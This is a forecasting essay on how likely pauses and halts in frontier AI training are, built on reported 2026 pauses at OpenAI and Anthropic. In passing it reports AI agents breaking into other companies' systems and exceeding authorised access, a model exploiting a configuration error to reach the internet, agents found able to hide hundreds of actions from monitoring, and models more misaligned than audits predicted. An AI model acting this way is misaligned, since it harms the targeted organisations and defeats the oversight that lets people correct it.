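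In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

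Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a separate one during a British government test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company paused some training for several weeks. The pause applied only to higher-risk training environments. OODA Loop reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but that some of those environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

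OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The Anthropic postponement mentioned earlier came next. It affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced it on 30 November. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, he stressed that no security incident had prompted it.

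| Company and start | What stopped | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Resumed |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by the end of August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
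| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Due to start in January |

UA.News adds that Anthropic will extend the last of these if its security isn't good enough by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but that is another product delay.

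Suppose the modeller defines the event as a pause of at least two weeks in some frontier training at one company. The record since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 covers about four years and contains three events, if she counts Anthropic's planned six-week pause. OpenAI's September pause is three days too short to count. The same prior as before gives a rate of 0.875 a year and a 54% chance of another such pause in the next year. If she instead defines the event as a halt of a year or more, the record contains no events and the chance of one in the next year is 10.6%.

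Even the count of three is debatable. Treating OpenAI's largest run as a separate pause gives four events and a 63% chance. Someone who thinks a wave of break-ins by AI agents caused both summer pauses might count them as one, which gives two events and a 43% chance.

The count also depends on what the companies disclose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It still argues that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Companies may also have paused training before 2026 without telling anyone, so years counted as having no pauses may have had some.

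The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. All three pauses fell within the last five months of the four-year record. If they were independent and equally likely at any time in those four years, the chance of that would be about one in 900. The rate has almost certainly risen, so the 54% may well be too low for 2027. A rate that rises with AI capability would fit the record better, although three events are too few to show how steeply it should rise.

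For the year-long halt, the 10.6% depends almost entirely on the prior, as the estimate for an international halt did earlier.

### What short pauses reveal about long ones

The pauses are some evidence that a longer halt is possible, because two companies in a close race accepted delays they could have avoided. Anthropic paused even though it had earlier said it wouldn't need to if its safety guardrails were followed, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026). There is also pressure to slow down further. Nolan reports that over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. Some people in the industry believed that the summer pauses were a direct result of the letter.

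But a long halt would need different decisions by different people. OpenAI ended its pauses when its engineers had fixed enough of the security problems, and it needed nobody else's agreement to start or stop. According to a report described by Fudan University, a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, because its rivals would pull ahead. In the joint pause the report describes, laboratories in several countries would stop together, with verification. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announces his company's six-week delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he evidently doesn't see the delay as a step towards a year-long halt.

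Extrapolating from the lengths of the short pauses doesn't help much either. Suppose a pause that has lasted two weeks goes on for another four on average, with the same chance of ending in each week it continues. Its chance of lasting a year is about one in 270,000. Suppose instead that the chance of a pause outlasting a given length is inversely proportional to that length, so that half of the two-week pauses last four weeks and a quarter last eight. The chance of lasting a year is then 2/52, or nearly 4%. Four observations between 11 days and six weeks can't distinguish well between these curves. Reactor engineers had the same difficulty in extrapolating from leaks to broken pipes, but they could use the physics of steel to choose a curve.

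A company's pause can delay the milestone by less than the length of the pause. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company that pauses for six weeks is only one month ahead of its nearest rival, the rival reaches the milestone first, and the milestone is delayed by one month instead of six weeks. A simulation of the leading company's progress should therefore limit the delay from a one-company pause to the length of that company's lead.

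Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Because this delay comes with every such model, the modeller should add it to every run in which the rule applies rather than treat it as a random shock.

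### Near misses and leading indicators

There are no government halts to count, so a modeller might look at near misses, the incidents that could have led to one. At least six were disclosed between July and September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and the British test and OpenAI's September incident bring the total to six. None led to a binding halt. At the usual 95% level, that record rules out only chances above 39% that the next such incident will lead to one.

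Counts of near misses also rise when people look harder. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Google's model had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A modeller who plotted these incidents by date of disclosure would see a sudden rise caused partly by increased checking.

It isn't obvious whether a near miss should raise or lower the estimated risk of a disaster. It shows that something can go wrong, but also that something prevented the worst this time, and it usually leads to repairs. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood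 Research had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The modeller has to judge how much the repairs changed the rate, because a count from before the repairs doesn't measure their effect.

Leading indicators are signs that tend to come before an event. Their weight depends on how much more often they appear when the event is coming than when it isn't. Suppose a bill to restrict AI training passes a committee in 60% of the years that precede a halt and in 10% of other years. The committee's approval then multiplies the odds of a halt by six, which raises a 1% probability to 5.7%. Scientists can estimate such percentages for volcanoes from instruments and past eruptions, but a halt has never happened, so the 60% is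 also a guess.

The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the indicator would have shown one had there been danger. Anthropic found that its models later displayed more severe misalignment than its pre-release audits had warned of. If an audit catches half of all dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, a clean result cuts the odds of danger only by about half.

### Forecasts that change the event

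Amodei objects to treating the danger as a fixed rate. In Part 2 of his essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", because people's choices change the size of the risk. His own forecasts may also influence those choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and gave this as a reason to slow down. Two months later, he announced the delay to pretraining. If other companies and governments followed, a forecast of fast progress would have helped cause the slowdown that made it wrong.

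The AI Futures Project is in a similar position. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks would have to last many years. The group is therefore trying to prevent the future it forecasts. This is a good reason to check the inputs, which the group publishes, but it doesn't make the dates wrong.

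A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 30% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that cut the chance by half a point. Publishing 30% would lower the true chance to 15%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 20%, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that people's reactions change smoothly with the number. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, and predicting the reactions of governments and AI companies is about as hard as estimating the original probability.

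Readers also need to know that the chance would be 30% without the precautions, which the 20% forecast omits. The forecaster can publish both figures and say which one assumes the precautions. But if people take the precautions and no accident happens, nobody will be able to score the 30% forecast.
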